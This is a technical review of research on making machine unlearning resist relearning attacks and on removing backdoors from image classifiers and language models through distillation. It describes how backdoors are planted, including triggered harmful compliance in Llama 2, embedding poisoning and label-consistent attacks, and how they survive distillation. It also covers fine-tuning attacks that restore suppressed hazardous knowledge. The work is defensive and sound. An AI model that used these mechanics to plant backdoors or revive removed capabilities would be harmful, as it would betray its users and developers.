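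**Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** tries to make the unlearned state hard to leave. Ordinary unlearning can put a model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse it, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains. SAM looks for a flatter region by minimising the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta)$$

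If every nearby set of weights also behaves as unlearned, an attacker has to move further to bring the capability back.

**Representation noising (RepNoise)** adds noise to the model's internal representations of forget-set material, so that a later attack has less to build on.

**UNDIAL** is closer to UNDO because it also uses distillation. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced it as an alternative to methods that maximise the loss on unwanted text, which often become unstable. The model learns to match an adjusted version of its own logits. UNDIAL never deliberately damages the weights, so comparing it with UNDO gives some indication of whether distillation alone is enough.

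UNDO used an $\alpha$ of 0.6 here. GradDiff and MaxEnt again deteriorated quickly under attack, and SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect as the attacks grew stronger. After both 40 and 500 steps of relearning, UNDO gave a better trade-off between keeping wanted skills and preventing an attacker from recovering unwanted ones.

The methods did not use equal amounts of compute. MaxEnt took 100 steps in the language setting, and SAM and RepNoise build on the same kind of short unlearning run. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, UNDO had to distil on about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. The comparison shows that extra compute can produce robustness that the shorter methods did not reach, but it does not show which method would do best with equal compute.

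Later methods are hard to rank with the earlier ones because the attacks differ so much. *SHRED* (2026) describes another form of self-distillation without deliberate damage, and its relearning test used 40 examples for 200 steps. Lee and colleagues' attack on Korean used about 8 million tokens and the most effective of ten learning rates.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of the WMDP benchmark. Fine-tuning can undo unlearning in this setting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an attack in which fine-tuning an RMU model on ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities.

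The forget set was difficult to prepare because WMDP's collections of hazardous and harmless text differ in many ways besides the hazard, so a model could learn to tell them apart without unlearning the hazardous knowledge. The team had another model, Gemini Flash, write questions and answers from both collections, so that the two sets shared a format and differed mostly in subject. They then used RMU or MaxEnt to suppress the hazardous knowledge in the teacher.

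They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0 for the student, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. They distilled on 300 million tokens, mostly educational web pages and Wikipedia, with some synthetic conversations.

The attacks varied the data, its format, the length of the texts and the learning rate. Some also shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning, which is a milder form of the damage UNDO uses. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these attacks than to the others, so testing a defence against only one kind of fine-tuning can be misleading.

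UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods and both subjects, but its students scored 4.88 per cent lower on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Given this loss, UNDO had no clear lead. It was among the best methods on biology and competitive on cybersecurity, but SAM, RepNoise and the simpler methods offered similar trade-offs.

Lee and colleagues think the problem was too little distillation. Stronger damage should have made the student more robust, but they could not repair it:

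| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the student's score of 25 per cent was no better than guessing. Google had trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the repair used only 0.015 per cent as many. The team also lacked the original pretraining data, which may have covered the model's abilities better than their substitute did.

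If the 35 per cent from the language experiment carried over, repairing the model at an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would take about 700 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues' runs took around 7 hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip, so the longer run would take some 16,000 chip-hours, or three weeks on 32 chips. That is far more compute than the team used, but a company that trains such models could manage it. The 35 per cent is only a guess at this scale, though, because the 100-million-parameter language model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and Gemma-2-2B on many hundreds.

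The explanation fits the MMLU figures, but more distillation might not give UNDO a clear lead. A student with lasting general damage may be slow to relearn biology because it is a worse model, and some of that resistance could disappear as it recovers. Longer distillation also gives the student more chances to learn any traces of hazardous knowledge left in the teacher's soft labels. A run on much more data, with the relearning attack repeated at several points, would show which effect is larger. The largest published run of UNDO still appears to be the one on Gemma-2-2B.

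### Is half the robustness worth a third of the cost?

Fabien Roger liked the idea of UNDO but found the results underwhelming. In the published experiments, reaching a robustness score of 0.5 took around 30 per cent of the compute for training from scratch, which Roger called "brutally expensive". One might have hoped for nearly perfect robustness with 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, a budget that Roger pointed out the team had not tested.

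Bruce Lee agreed that this takes considerable compute, but argued that developers previously had to choose between a shallow method that an attacker would easily reverse and a full retraining run. Lee also thought that the score understates the method's effectiveness because the attack was so strong.

Addie Foote advised against treating the 30 per cent figure as fixed. Full distillation took about as much compute as training on filtered data in these experiments, though the team had expected it to take much less. Foote suggested two possible reasons. The team had kept the temperature at 1, and a different value might speed up learning. They had also pretrained their small models only briefly, which made distillation's compute look large by comparison. If full distillation took a tenth of the compute of pretraining, and UNDO's compute fell in proportion, half the robustness would take about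 3 per cent of pretraining compute.

Foote also pointed out that many companies distil their models anyway, so they could suppress the capability first with little extra compute. This is a strong argument for unlearning before distillation but a weaker one for UNDO, because a company that already plans to distil into fresh weights gets the full benefit and has no reason to use a partly damaged copy instead. UNDO is more relevant when the student would otherwise inherit weights, as pruned models do. Foote suggested starting such a student from a noised version of a smaller model, but the team has not tried this.

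Roger doubted that a developer would choose UNDO if it took half the compute of retraining, because it would add risk to an expensive operation and give less robustness than a full run. Roger later saw a better use for UNDO with about 10 per cent of the compute, as a trial before full distillation to check whether the suppressed teacher passes the capability on. This seems to be the most convincing use of UNDO given the compute it currently needs, although a small student with fresh weights could serve the same purpose.

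Some developers need neither. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents K-FADE, a method that takes little compute but does not withstand full fine-tuning. The developer can apply the same change to the weights again after fine-tuning, which preserves much of the unlearning. That would suit a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, but it would not protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker would not apply the change again.

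### Damaging only some of the weights

UNDO damages all the weights, including those that have little to do with the unwanted capability, and distillation has to repair them all. Roger's main suggestion was to add noise more selectively, and Foote agreed that this could make the method much faster.

The nearest published test of this idea comes from research on privacy. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, describe a method called RELOAD. It takes one training step away from the data to be forgotten, resets selected weights to fresh values, and fine-tunes the model on the data to be kept. To choose the weights, it gives each one a score:

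$$\text{KV}_k = \frac{|\nabla_k \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_k \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}| + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the slope of the loss on the data to be forgotten as weight $k$ changes, the denominator is the slope on all the training data, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RELOAD resets the weights with the lowest scores, on the reasoning that a weight with almost no slope on the data to be forgotten is already well fitted to it. But a weight unrelated to that data would also have almost no slope, so the score probably selects some unrelated weights too.

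Much of the forgetting seems to come from the reset. When Newatia and colleagues made an image classifier forget the digit 8, it still classified an example as an 8 after the first step, and as a 2 only after the reset. RELOAD also made a Llama model with 7 billion parameters forget particular people in under eight minutes, by changing less than 7 per cent of its weights.

This takes far less compute than UNDO, but the task is also much easier. Facts about a person are narrow and may sit in a small part of a network. Lee and colleagues expect targeted damage to work best for such facts, and to become harder as a capability becomes broader and more spread across the weights. Deception is a difficult case because it requires a model to track the truth, a plausible alternative and what the other person believes, and honest conversation requires much of this too. Newatia and colleagues judged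 their image classifiers by how closely they matched models retrained without the data, using accuracy and attacks that guess whether an example was in the training set. The bilingual model that imitated an English-only oracle showed that such measures can miss a suppressed capability.

Another approach, used in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is to train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in designated weights, which the developer can later remove. This doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

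Lee argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that robust unlearning requires enough damage to the weights, though such damage does not guarantee it. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and what it has to forget. Two studies of more selective unlearning cast some doubt on whether the damage has to be extensive.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports almost the opposite relationship between damage and robustness. Its experiments applied the same fine-tuning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs on WMDP. The attack could usually reverse only the unlearning that took place after the loss on retained data had risen by more than 0.1 per cent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also favours precise changes. Relearning easily reverses changes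 to the dominant components of a model's internal representations, so its MCU method targets the minor ones. MCU kept its advantage even over models that had unlearned equally well before the attack.

These results can be reconciled with UNDO. If an unlearning method works partly by breaking the model in general, an attacker's fine-tuning can repair the general damage and bring the capability back with it. UNDO does far more damage, but the developer repairs it before release, using labels from a teacher that no longer shows the capability. Selective methods would avoid most of that damage and repair if they held up under the same attacks. A fair test would run the same 500-step attack, with the same search over learning rates, on selective methods, UNDO and a model trained on filtered data.

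## Removing backdoors with a small set of clean data

Someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source usually doesn't have a large dataset to distil it on. Suppose the model classifies photographs and may contain a backdoor. The user has about 2,500 clean images, 5% of the original training set, and doesn't know what the trigger looks like. They want to stop the trigger from working while keeping the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

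A student with fresh weights would be the safest choice, but 2,500 images are too few to train one well. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained from scratch on 5 per cent of the training images (2,500) classified 61 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 86 per cent for a backdoored network of the same design. Soft labels would help, but probably not enough to close that gap. Methods for small datasets therefore keep most of the suspect model's weights and try to repair them.

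The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on the clean images with their correct labels. This helps, but unreliably, even though the argument about inputs outside the data suggests it should do little. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate, since a backdoor might depend on them, and then fine-tunes the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 99 to 37 per cent, and fine-pruning only to 67 per cent. They suspect fine-pruning did worse because the same neurons in their small network served both the backdoor and ordinary images.

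### Neural Attention Distillation

Li and colleagues' own method adds a distillation step to fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. Take the original model, with its backdoor intact, as the student.
3. Train the student on the same clean images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps at several depths.

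"Attention" here has nothing to do with the attention mechanism in transformers, which controls how much each token draws on the others. These are convolutional networks, in which each layer has many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. An attention map combines all the channels of a layer into a single grid:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

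where $F_i$ is the grid for channel $i$ and $C$ is the number of channels. The map is large wherever the layer responds strongly. In a model with a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard in the corner, the map for a triggered image is bright in that corner and dark elsewhere.

The loss for one layer compares the teacher's map with the student's, after dividing each by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \left\| \frac{A(F_T)}{\|A(F_T)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S)}{\|A(F_S)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

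Take a layer with two channels and only four positions:

| Position | Student's channels | Student's map | Teacher's channels | Teacher's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3, 0 | 9 | 3, 0 | 9 |
| Top right | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The student's map has length √(81 + 1 + 1 + 16), or 9.95, and the teacher's has length 9.17. Dividing each map by its length gives 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 for the student and 0.98, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11 for the teacher. The loss is 0.30, and nearly all of it comes from the bottom right. The loss falls to zero if the student's second channel drops from 2 to 1 there.

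The full loss adds the map losses from three depths in the network to the ordinary cross-entropy on the correct labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{3} \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}^{(l)}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much matching the teacher's maps counts.

### Results with 5 per cent of the data

Li and colleagues tested six kinds of backdoor, five on CIFAR-10 and the last on traffic signs. They also compared their method with mode connectivity repair, which trains a curve of intermediate networks between two copies of the backdoored model and keeps one from partway along it. The figures are attack success rates, except in the last row:

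| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Mode connectivity repair | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (checkerboard in a corner) | 100% | 17.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojan (square computed from the network) | 100% | 71.8% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Blend (faint noise over the image) | 99.97% | 36.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label (grid and noise, labels correct) | 99.2% | 75.1% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
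| SIG (faint stripes) | 99.9% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Refool (a reflection) | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| Average accuracy on clean images | 83.50% | 80.61% | 79.81% | 80.83% |

Attention distillation with only 1 per cent of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10) reduced average attack success to 35.93 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by 4.69 percentage points. With 20 per cent of the data, it removed the backdoors almost completely.

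They also designed a trigger to defeat the method. It sat in the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are, so the backdoor hardly shifted the attention map. At full strength, this trigger still worked 91 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, but only 6 per cent of the time after attention distillation.

### Why it works, and how sensitive it is

Matching the summed attention maps seems to be essential. When Li and colleagues made the student match the teacher's raw activations channel by channel instead, the BadNets attack still succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent with the summed maps. They argue that clean images activate the backdoor's neurons only weakly, so comparing neurons one by one gives almost no signal about them. A summed map combines these neurons with the others, so a mismatch at one place in the image affects every channel that is active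 there.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the slope of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$, so a neuron that stays inactive on clean images gets no correction from the map either. Li and colleagues also enlarged their small dataset by shifting images, which leaves black borders, and by cutting out small squares. They suggest that the borders can resemble a black-and-white trigger. If so, the data contained something like the trigger, paired with the correct label.

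Some of the effect may also come from damaging the network and then repairing it, as in UNDO. After one pass through the data, the BadNets student's accuracy had fallen from 86 to 47 per cent, and attack success was 1.4 per cent. By the fifth pass, accuracy had recovered to 82 per cent, while attack success had risen only to 4.2 per cent. Training began at a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for fine-tuning, so the first pass probably disrupted much of the network.

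The choices a user has to make affect the result in different ways.

The fine-tuned teacher still has some of the backdoor, but the student ends up with less of it. Li and colleagues also tried teachers without a backdoor, which they trained from scratch on the 5 per cent. These teachers reduced average attack success by more than 80 percentage points and did better than fine-tuned ones against the Trojan attack. But they were poor classifiers, so their students lost accuracy. Even with 20 per cent of the data, a clean teacher lowered attack success by only 0.15 points more than a fine-tuned one, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points more.

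Increasing the weight β removes more of the backdoor, but too large a value ruins the model. At β = 50,000, the student lost more than half its accuracy. Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a real user could not do without knowing the attack. They recommend increasing β until accuracy on clean images falls below an acceptable level. This rule requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the table above does not show how well it works.

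Li and colleagues recommend stopping training once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off, at around the fifth pass. Over 20 passes, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. Repeating the whole procedure five times did not help either, and in some cases attack success rose by about 2 points. Users can measure accuracy on clean images but not the attack success rate, so they have to trust that the two level off at a similar time.

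Small differences between these results may not mean much. Li and colleagues compared several formulas for the map and found that summing the channels left attack success at 6.9 per cent, while averaging them left it at 12.3. These two versions are mathematically the same, because averaging only divides the whole map by $C$, and the loss divides each map by its length. The gap of more than 5 points presumably reflects random variation between runs.

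### Matching the relations between layers

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that comparing one layer at a time leaves out how the layers relate to one another. Their method treats the attention maps at different depths as the nodes of a graph. An edge between two nodes is the distance between the two maps, once they have been resized to match:

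$$E_{ij} = \|A_i - A_j\|_2$$

The student then has to match three things:

- **Nodes:** the teacher's map at each depth, as in Neural Attention Distillation.
- **Edges:** the teacher's distances between depths. The loss is the average squared difference.
- **Embeddings:** the teacher's maps at all depths at once. A small learned component decides how closely each of the student's maps should follow each of the teacher's.

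For one triggered image, two of the teacher's edges were 0.890 and 0.873. The student from Neural Attention Distillation had 0.984 and 0.734, and the student from the new method had 0.913 and 0.794. The squared differences from the teacher add up to 0.028 for Neural Attention Distillation and 0.007 for the new method, so the new method's student was about four times closer by this measure.

Adding the parts one at a time, with 5 per cent of the data and the same six kinds of attack, gave these averages:

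| Training | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| Fine-tuning and nodes | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| Fine-tuning, nodes and edges | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| Fine-tuning, nodes, edges and embeddings | 2.41% | 80.38% |

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare, because the third is essentially Neural Attention Distillation. Li and colleagues had found that this method beat fine-tuning by 30 percentage points, but here it did so by 0.6, and it did slightly worse than fine-tuning against the striped trigger. Some of the attacks were weaker to begin with, such as the clean-label backdoor, which worked only 46 per cent of the time before any defence. Xia and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models ten extra passes through the data, which may have removed more of the backdoor.

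The edges and embeddings helped more when clean data was very scarce. With 1 per cent of the training set, both distillation methods reduced attack success to a few per cent, but the model's accuracy was 64.1 per cent after Neural Attention Distillation and 76.6 per cent after the graph method.

### Distilling into a partly randomised copy

Both of these methods need labels and a teacher that fine-tuning has already partly cleaned. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, needed neither. Their teacher is the backdoored model itself. The student is a copy in which they replace some of the weights in each layer with fresh random ones:

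$$W_{\text{student}} = (1-m) \odot W_{\text{teacher}} + m \odot W_{\text{random}}$$

Here $m$ is a random pattern of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The student then learns to match the teacher's soft labels on clean images by minimizing the KL divergence between them and its own outputs.

This is ordinary distillation on restricted data, from a teacher that still has its backdoor. The random weights break part of the backdoor mechanism that the student copied, and the clean images do not train the student to rebuild it. An attacker who expects this defense can try to design a backdoor that transfers to the student through clean data, but none of the six attacks tested was designed to do that.

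UNDO shrinks every weight, whereas Pang and colleagues leave about 80 per cent of the weights untouched and replace the rest with random values. In an 18-layer ResNet, they replaced 1 per cent of the weights in the earliest layers, rising in steps to 27 per cent in the last two blocks. Randomising only the early layers had destroyed the model's ability to classify ordinary images without breaking the link between trigger and target class, while randomising only the later layers had preserved that ability and partly broken the link.

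The exact distribution mattered less than this suggests:

| Where the random weights go | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly early layers | 2.11% | 86.30% |
| Evenly across layers | 3.87% | 91.39% |
| Mostly later layers | 3.74% | 91.59% |

Concentrating the damage in the early layers lowered accuracy by 5 points, but spreading it evenly across layers worked almost as well as the tuned distribution. This helps users who don't know which layers to choose in an unfamiliar network.

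### The label-consistent attack

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to images of all kinds and relabels them as the target class. Someone looking through the data might notice a picture of a dog labelled "aeroplane". In a label-consistent attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The attacker also adds noise that makes the object harder to recognise, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger.

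Pang and colleagues tested seven defences against this attack on CIFAR-10. Their own method had 2,500 unlabelled images, while the others had 2,500 labelled ones.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 94.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.14% | 93.49% |
| Fine-pruning | 60.23% | 93.88% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 52.74% | 93.38% |
| Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning | 21.41% | 92.72% |
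| Mode connectivity repair | 5.33% | 88.18% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.62% | 91.30% |
| Partly randomised student | 1.81% | 93.17% |

Li and colleagues had reported 9.2 per cent for attention distillation against essentially the same attack. One likely reason for the difference is that the fine-tuned model, at 97 per cent attack success, was hardly cleaner than the original, so a student would have gained little from a similar teacher. Pang and colleagues also ran every defence for 100 passes through the data, whereas Li and colleagues had seen overfitting to the teacher within 20. The comparison may therefore be unfair to attention distillation, though a defence that depends on stopping at the right time is also less useful to someone who cannot measure attack success.

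The partly randomised student's attack success rate, averaged over six attacks, was 3.74 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 per cent on traffic signs. With attention distillation, the rates were 11.26 and 31.83 per cent.

Distillation into the partly randomised student was weakest against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. The attack still worked 9.86 per cent of the time, compared with 0.98 per cent after plain fine-tuning. Doubling the clean data raised the rate to 16.67 per cent. The rate dropped to 3.16 per cent when the student received only the teacher's top answer for each image. This would fit the leakage through soft labels described earlier, if some ordinary images look slightly warped and the teacher gives the target class a little extra probability on them.

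Using images from outside the model's ten classes made such leaks larger:

| Images used to clean the CIFAR-10 model | Average attack success | WaNet | Blended noise | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | 3.74% | 9.86% | 4.90% | 91.59% |
| Traffic signs, 2,500 images | 17.99% | 83.89% | 6.68% | 82.59% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2,500 varied photographs | 15.32% | 7.62% | 61.75% | 91.06% |
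| 20,000 photographs from a thousand classes | 9.71% | 22.60% | 11.87% | 91.99% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that the simple shapes of traffic signs set off the warping backdoor. They also suspect that some photographs from the internet contain faint noise much like the blended trigger, which would explain why adding more Tiny-ImageNet pictures sometimes increased attack success. "Clean" images therefore must not resemble the trigger, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check this. Variety seems to help. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, attack success tended to fall as the number of classes went up.

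### How attention distillation fares now

Most of these experiments used small images and a few well-known attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73 per cent tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then reran more than a dozen defences on three datasets of increasing difficulty.

Neural Attention Distillation was among the best defences on MNIST and the best overall on CIFAR-100. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded about 25 per cent of the time after the defence, and accuracy was between the mid-60s and the mid-70s. Simple triggers such as a corner patch succeeded 1 per cent of the time or less, so harder attacks presumably account for most of the 25 per cent. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, accuracy collapsed with every network tested.

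That collapse may be partly due to the settings. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default values and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. Attention distillation is probably one of them, since too large a β alone can ruin a model. But a user with one suspect model and no knowledge of the attack would have trouble finding better settings. Metasift, the only defence that worked on ImageNet, screens the data before training, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model.

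Newer repair methods do better with the same 5 per cent of clean data. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest change to the network's last internal layer that would make it put every clean image into one particular class. For a class with a backdoor, this change is unusually small, because the attacker has already made that class easy to reach. They then fine-tune the model to give the right answer even when they add the change. Their averages over six attacks include two other recent methods:

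| Method | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning towards a flat minimum) | 2.0% | 92.9% | 34.1% | 94.6% |
| SAU (training against adversarial images) | 1.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 92.9% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 2.4% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% |

The table omits attention distillation, which suggests that researchers no longer treat it as a leading method. It also omits label-consistent attacks, so it does not show whether the newer methods work against them where fine-tuning failed. A good average can hide a complete failure, as on traffic signs, where FT-SAM left the BadNets backdoor working 100 per cent of the time.

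Attention distillation had almost no effect on the backdoor described in *HAMLOCK* (2025), which is split between the model and the hardware it runs on. All the success rates in this section come from tests soon after the repair, so they don't show whether a little further training would bring the backdoor back.

### Adapting the idea to language models

An attention map needs a grid of positions and a set of channels, so the original Neural Attention Distillation method cannot be applied directly to text. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports a test on a model that takes both images and text. The researchers could apply the method only to the part that processes images. Attack success fell only from 92.00 to 89.33 per cent, and the model's score on ordinary questions about images fell from 60.45 to 57.17.

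Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, built a version for text that does use transformer attention. They worked with BERT, an older language model that people often fine-tune as a classifier, and had it judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The trigger was an odd word such as "cf", which flipped the judgement. Their method has two steps:

1. Take 20 per cent of the clean training data and split some of the words at random, so that "stirring, funny" becomes "st irring, fu nny". Retrain a copy of the backdoored model on the result. This copy is the teacher.
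2. Train the original backdoored model to match the teacher's attention matrices and internal states on the same split text, while also predicting the correct labels.

Attack success on one of their two review datasets was as follows:

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean text | Teacher (split words) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.9% | 65.0% | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Layer weight poisoning | 94.4% | 93.4% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
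| Embedding poisoning | 95.2% | 93.8% | 38.4% | 12.8% |

Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original. Embedding poisoning is a real example of the argument about inputs outside the data. The attacker changes only the list of numbers that represents a single rare word, and ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor. Splitting words probably helps because it trains the rest of the network to handle unusual fragments. Simply inserting a made-up word, "cb", into the clean text left both poisoning attacks working more than 93 per cent of the time.

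As with the image version, the student was cleaner than the teacher, but matching attention was only part of the reason. Against embedding poisoning, leaving out the attention term raised attack success from 12.8 to 36.8 per cent, and leaving out the internal-state term raised it to 45.7 per cent. Ding and colleagues also adjusted the weights of these terms for each attack, as Li and colleagues had done with β. They tested only single-word triggers.

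A chatbot differs greatly from a two-way classifier because it can produce any text, and its backdoor might be a subtle change in what it writes. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) proposes a method for larger language models that drops the attention maps and uses a small clean model as the teacher and the large poisoned model as the student. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs and internal features, and only a small share of its parameters change. This avoids the problem of a partly cleaned teacher. However, in Li and colleagues' experiments, clean teachers trained on little data removed the backdoor but made the student less accurate, and the same could happen here. The user also has to find a small model that they have good reason to believe is clean.

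## Backdoors that survive distillation on clean data

A developer with plenty of clean data can distil a suspect model into a separate student instead of repairing it. If the data never triggers the backdoor, the student should not learn it, and for ordinary backdoors in image classifiers this works almost perfectly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, distilled backdoored ImageNet classifiers on clean photographs. They measured attack success for four standard backdoors and two pairs of networks:

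| Backdoor | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99.00% | 0.12% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.64% | 0.12% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 98.25% | 0.58% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% | 96.37% | 0.98% |

ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a network with no backdoor would put about 0.1 per cent of images into the attacker's class. Most of the students are at that level, and they also kept their accuracy. The ResNet-18 student of the BadNets teacher classified 71.0 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 70.5 per cent for a student whose teacher had no backdoor. The WaNet backdoor had survived better in Pang and colleagues' partly randomised copies, but those copies kept most of the teacher's weights and were trained on far fewer images.

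Early results on language models were similar. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six versions of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 of the same size, using soft labels and Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions. With the trigger present, the students complied with 0.7 to 5.7 per cent of 300 harmful requests. The trigger did not raise the compliance rate of three students, and it raised that of the other three by at most about 3 percentage points, or nine requests.

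Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, planted a refusal backdoor with a rare trigger in three model families, with three random seeds for each. When no prompt in the distillation data contained the trigger, the students gave the planted refusal to at most 2.4 per cent of triggered prompts, even though soft labels made up half the loss.

### When the distillation images are synthetic or unrelated

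Distillation data can be free of triggers and still pass a backdoor from teacher to student. Developers often can't get the teacher's original training data, or anything like it, because of privacy law or commercial secrecy. Data-free distillation instead uses synthetic images or images of other subjects.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 with four sources of images. The sources were 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, two methods that generate synthetic images, and patches cut from a single photograph, as in Asano and Saeed's experiment. They counted a backdoor as transferred if it worked more than 90 per cent of the time in the student.

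None of the ten backdoors transferred through the real images, although one still worked about 18 per cent of the time. Between three and eight transferred through each of the other sources. On a traffic-sign dataset, synthetic images passed on every backdoor that Hong and colleagues tried.

They suggest different causes for synthetic and unrelated images. A common way to make synthetic images is to train a generator to find inputs on which the student and teacher disagree, since the student has most to learn from these. Suppose the student has no backdoor yet. On an ordinary picture of a dog, the teacher might give "dog" a probability of 90% and the student 80%. If we count all the other classes as one, the KL divergence is 0.04. On a picture with the trigger, the teacher might give the attacker's class 99% and the student 1%. The divergence is then 4.5, more than a hundred times larger.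 Training the generator to increase disagreement can therefore push its images towards the trigger, even though the developer has never seen the trigger.

The teacher plays no part in making the patches, so they can't have this problem, and the backdoor must pass through the soft labels. Hong and colleagues suspect that the teacher's predictions are uncertain on unfamiliar images, and that some of these images partly activate the same neurons as the trigger. To check, they trained a simple classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones using the teacher's logits, then applied it to the patches. It flagged three to four times as many patches for a backdoor that transferred as for one that did not. This compares only two backdoors, and the same test on synthetic images gave no clear answer.

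The explanation does fit other results, though. Asano and Saeed's student learned to recognise pandas from patches of a city street image, and a student can pick up a backdoor from the teacher's small probabilities in the same way. The explanation also fits Pang and colleagues' result, in which the WaNet backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model survived distillation on images of traffic signs.

### How the defence works

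Hong and colleagues' defence first looks for suspicious images. It makes a copy of the teacher and randomly reorders the channels in the last few layers. An ordinary image activates many channels, so the shuffling usually ruins the prediction. A backdoor tends to depend on a few very active channels, and its prediction often survives. The score for an image $x$ is

$$S(x) = \ln \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{T}(x) \,\|\, T(x)\big)$$

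where $T$ is the teacher and $\tilde{T}$ the shuffled copy. A low score is suspicious. Two invented images show the difference:

| Image | Top class, teacher | Same class, shuffled copy | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 95% | 20% | 1.91 | 0.6 |
| Dog with trigger | 99% | 95% | 0.04 | −3.2 |

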